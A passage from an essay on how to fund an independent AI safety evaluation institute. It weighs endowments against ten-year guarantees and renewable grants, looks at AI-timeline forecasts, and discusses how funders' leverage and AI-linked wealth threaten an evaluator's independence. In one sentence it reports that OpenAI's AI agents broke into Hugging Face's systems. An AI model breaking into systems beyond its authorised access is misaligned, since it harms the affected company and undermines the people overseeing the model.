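A ten-year guarantee is much cheaper. At the same rate of return, about $97 million invested today would pay $12 million at the end of each of the next ten years. The other $203 million of the endowment pays for everything after year 10. Endowing only the 12-person core would take $90 million, slightly less than a ten-year guarantee for the whole institute.

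Rank's respondents thought a Canadian network could not raise C$25 million to C$30 million, a modest amount by comparison. At 4 percent, that sum would have yielded C$1 million to C$1.2 million a year, about a third of an average network's grant, and companies would have had to pay the rest. Replacing the whole grant would have taken nearly C$90 million. The capital was to come from inventions, and universities that owned part of them would have claimed a share of the proceeds. A safety institute has fewer inventions to sell, and most of its natural customers are the companies it evaluates.

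So the capital would have to come from a government or a donor, and there may soon be more donors who can afford it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. His figure is a projection from a model, but $300 million would be less than 1 percent of it.

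In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) notes that Anthropic has since gone public, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low". If the shares lost 80 percent of their value, a $300 million endowment still held in them would fall to $60 million and pay for eight people. An institute that receives shares should sell them quickly and buy other assets.

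### Ten years, if AI changes everything in two

Any long commitment now also involves a bet on how soon AI will replace human researchers. A ten-year commitment that began in January 2027 would run until the end of 2036.

In November 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all expected AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The same forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. But he sees a roughly 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should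 do next*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that discussion, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

If the change comes at the end of 2027, the institute will have spent $12 million of its $120 million. By Patel's date it could have spent up to $48 million, and by Erdil's median it could have spent the full $120 million.

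To see what this does to the value of the promise, compare it with a five-year award that the funder can renew. The longer promise helps mainly in the first five years, because by year 6 a renewed group also has five years guaranteed. Suppose it raises output in those years by a fraction $g$, through better recruits and bolder projects. In return the funder gives up its right to stop after year 5. If there is a probability $q$ that AI has made the group's work worthless by then, the funder expects to waste that fraction of the second $60 million. Valuing work at what it costs, the ten-year promise is worth making when

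$$g > q$$

Someone who expects the change in 2027 might give it an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of 2031. Spreading Erdil's remaining probability evenly between 2029 and 2040 gives a little under 30 percent, though Erdil's two forecasts are about slightly different events. The next table shows the gain in output that a ten-year promise would need under each forecast. The last column assumes that an evaluator's work would lose its value in only one case out of three.

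| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2031 | Gain needed if AI takes over all the group's work | Gain needed for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change expected in 2027 | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| Median of 2040 | 28% | 28% | 9% |

The Howard Hughes appointments brought much more than time, yet they raised the number of papers by only 39 percent. A promise of time alone is unlikely to do as much, so a gain of 80 percent is unrealistic and 28 percent is doubtful. Nine percent seems achievable. On these guesses, an evaluator under the short forecast needs about the same gain as a theory group under the long one. A funder should think as hard about whether the work will still be useful after the change as about when the change will come.

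Some outside evaluators' work seems to influence forecasts on the most urgent question in AI forecasting. The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and wants people to choose work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. For technical people outside the companies, Jurkovic recommends measuring AI progress and investigating incidents from inside the companies, to prepare for a pause in development. On this timeline, money that arrives in 2033 would be no use unless there were a pause. If there were one, somebody would have to keep checking that companies observed it for as long as it lasted, so even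 a funder with very short timelines has a reason to keep a core of evaluators in place.

A funder who thinks 2027 matters most would also want the institute to spend faster than $12 million a year. The funder could guarantee $60 million and let the institute decide how quickly to use it. At $24 million a year, the money would last two and a half years. Hiring might not keep up, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found with its largest grant, though an institute can buy computing more quickly than it can recruit.

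Rewriting the terms whenever forecasts change would be a mistake, because staff could not rely on a guarantee that depended on the latest forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave only even odds that AI would replace researchers before 2029.

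Early renewal works reasonably well under either forecast. An institute that opened in January 2027 would have guaranteed money until the end of 2031, which covers the years that people with short timelines worry about most. The funder would decide again at the end of 2029, when it should be much clearer which forecasters were right. If it decided to stop, it would owe only the $16.8 million taper.

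### Renewal as leverage

An evaluator's findings can cost its funders money, which is rarely true of a materials laboratory's. Each renewal gives an unhappy funder a chance to retaliate. Over ten years, early renewal creates three such chances and late renewal two, but the early ones are less threatening. An evaluator with six months of funding left has a strong reason to soften a report, while one with two years left could publish and look for another funder.

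A hard stop removes the first funder's leverage over renewal, but staff will be looking for jobs in the last two or three years, and the companies they evaluate are among the most likely employers. Core staff on permanent contracts would be less exposed to this conflict of interest. An endowment protects the institute from both problems, but makes it hard for anyone to close a bad institute.

Funders can also interfere in small ways between renewals. When Williams and Lewis asked directors of former Engineering Research Centers what was most gratifying about life after NSF funding, the directors named the absence of reporting, oversight and micromanagement. Those directors ran engineering laboratories with no reason to embarrass their funder, whereas a safety research institution may have to publish findings that do.

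The source of the money is harder to fix. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an amount that would fund the 40-person institute for three years. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of what those companies are worth, since the next wave of donations depends on their share prices. An evaluator can notice the conflict of interest even if a donor with a large holding never mentions it.

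Having several funders helps only if their interests and fortunes differ. Chen counts AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of safety money exposed to an AI crash, and suspects that other large donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Three such donors could all withdraw in the same month. One of Chen's commenters wondered whether that would matter, because safety funding might be worth much less after a crash. That may be right if a crash stops progress, but not if companies in financial trouble keep running their most capable models and cut their safety teams to save money.

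A funder can use the original contract to give up some of its leverage over the evaluator. It can hand the renewal decision to reviewers with no stake in AI companies, publish their reasons, and guarantee that the evaluator may publish without the funder's approval. It can also limit its share of the evaluator's funding. If a government, a donor with AI wealth and a donor without it each paid $4 million a year, the loss of any one would leave enough money for 26 people, more than twice the size of the permanent core.
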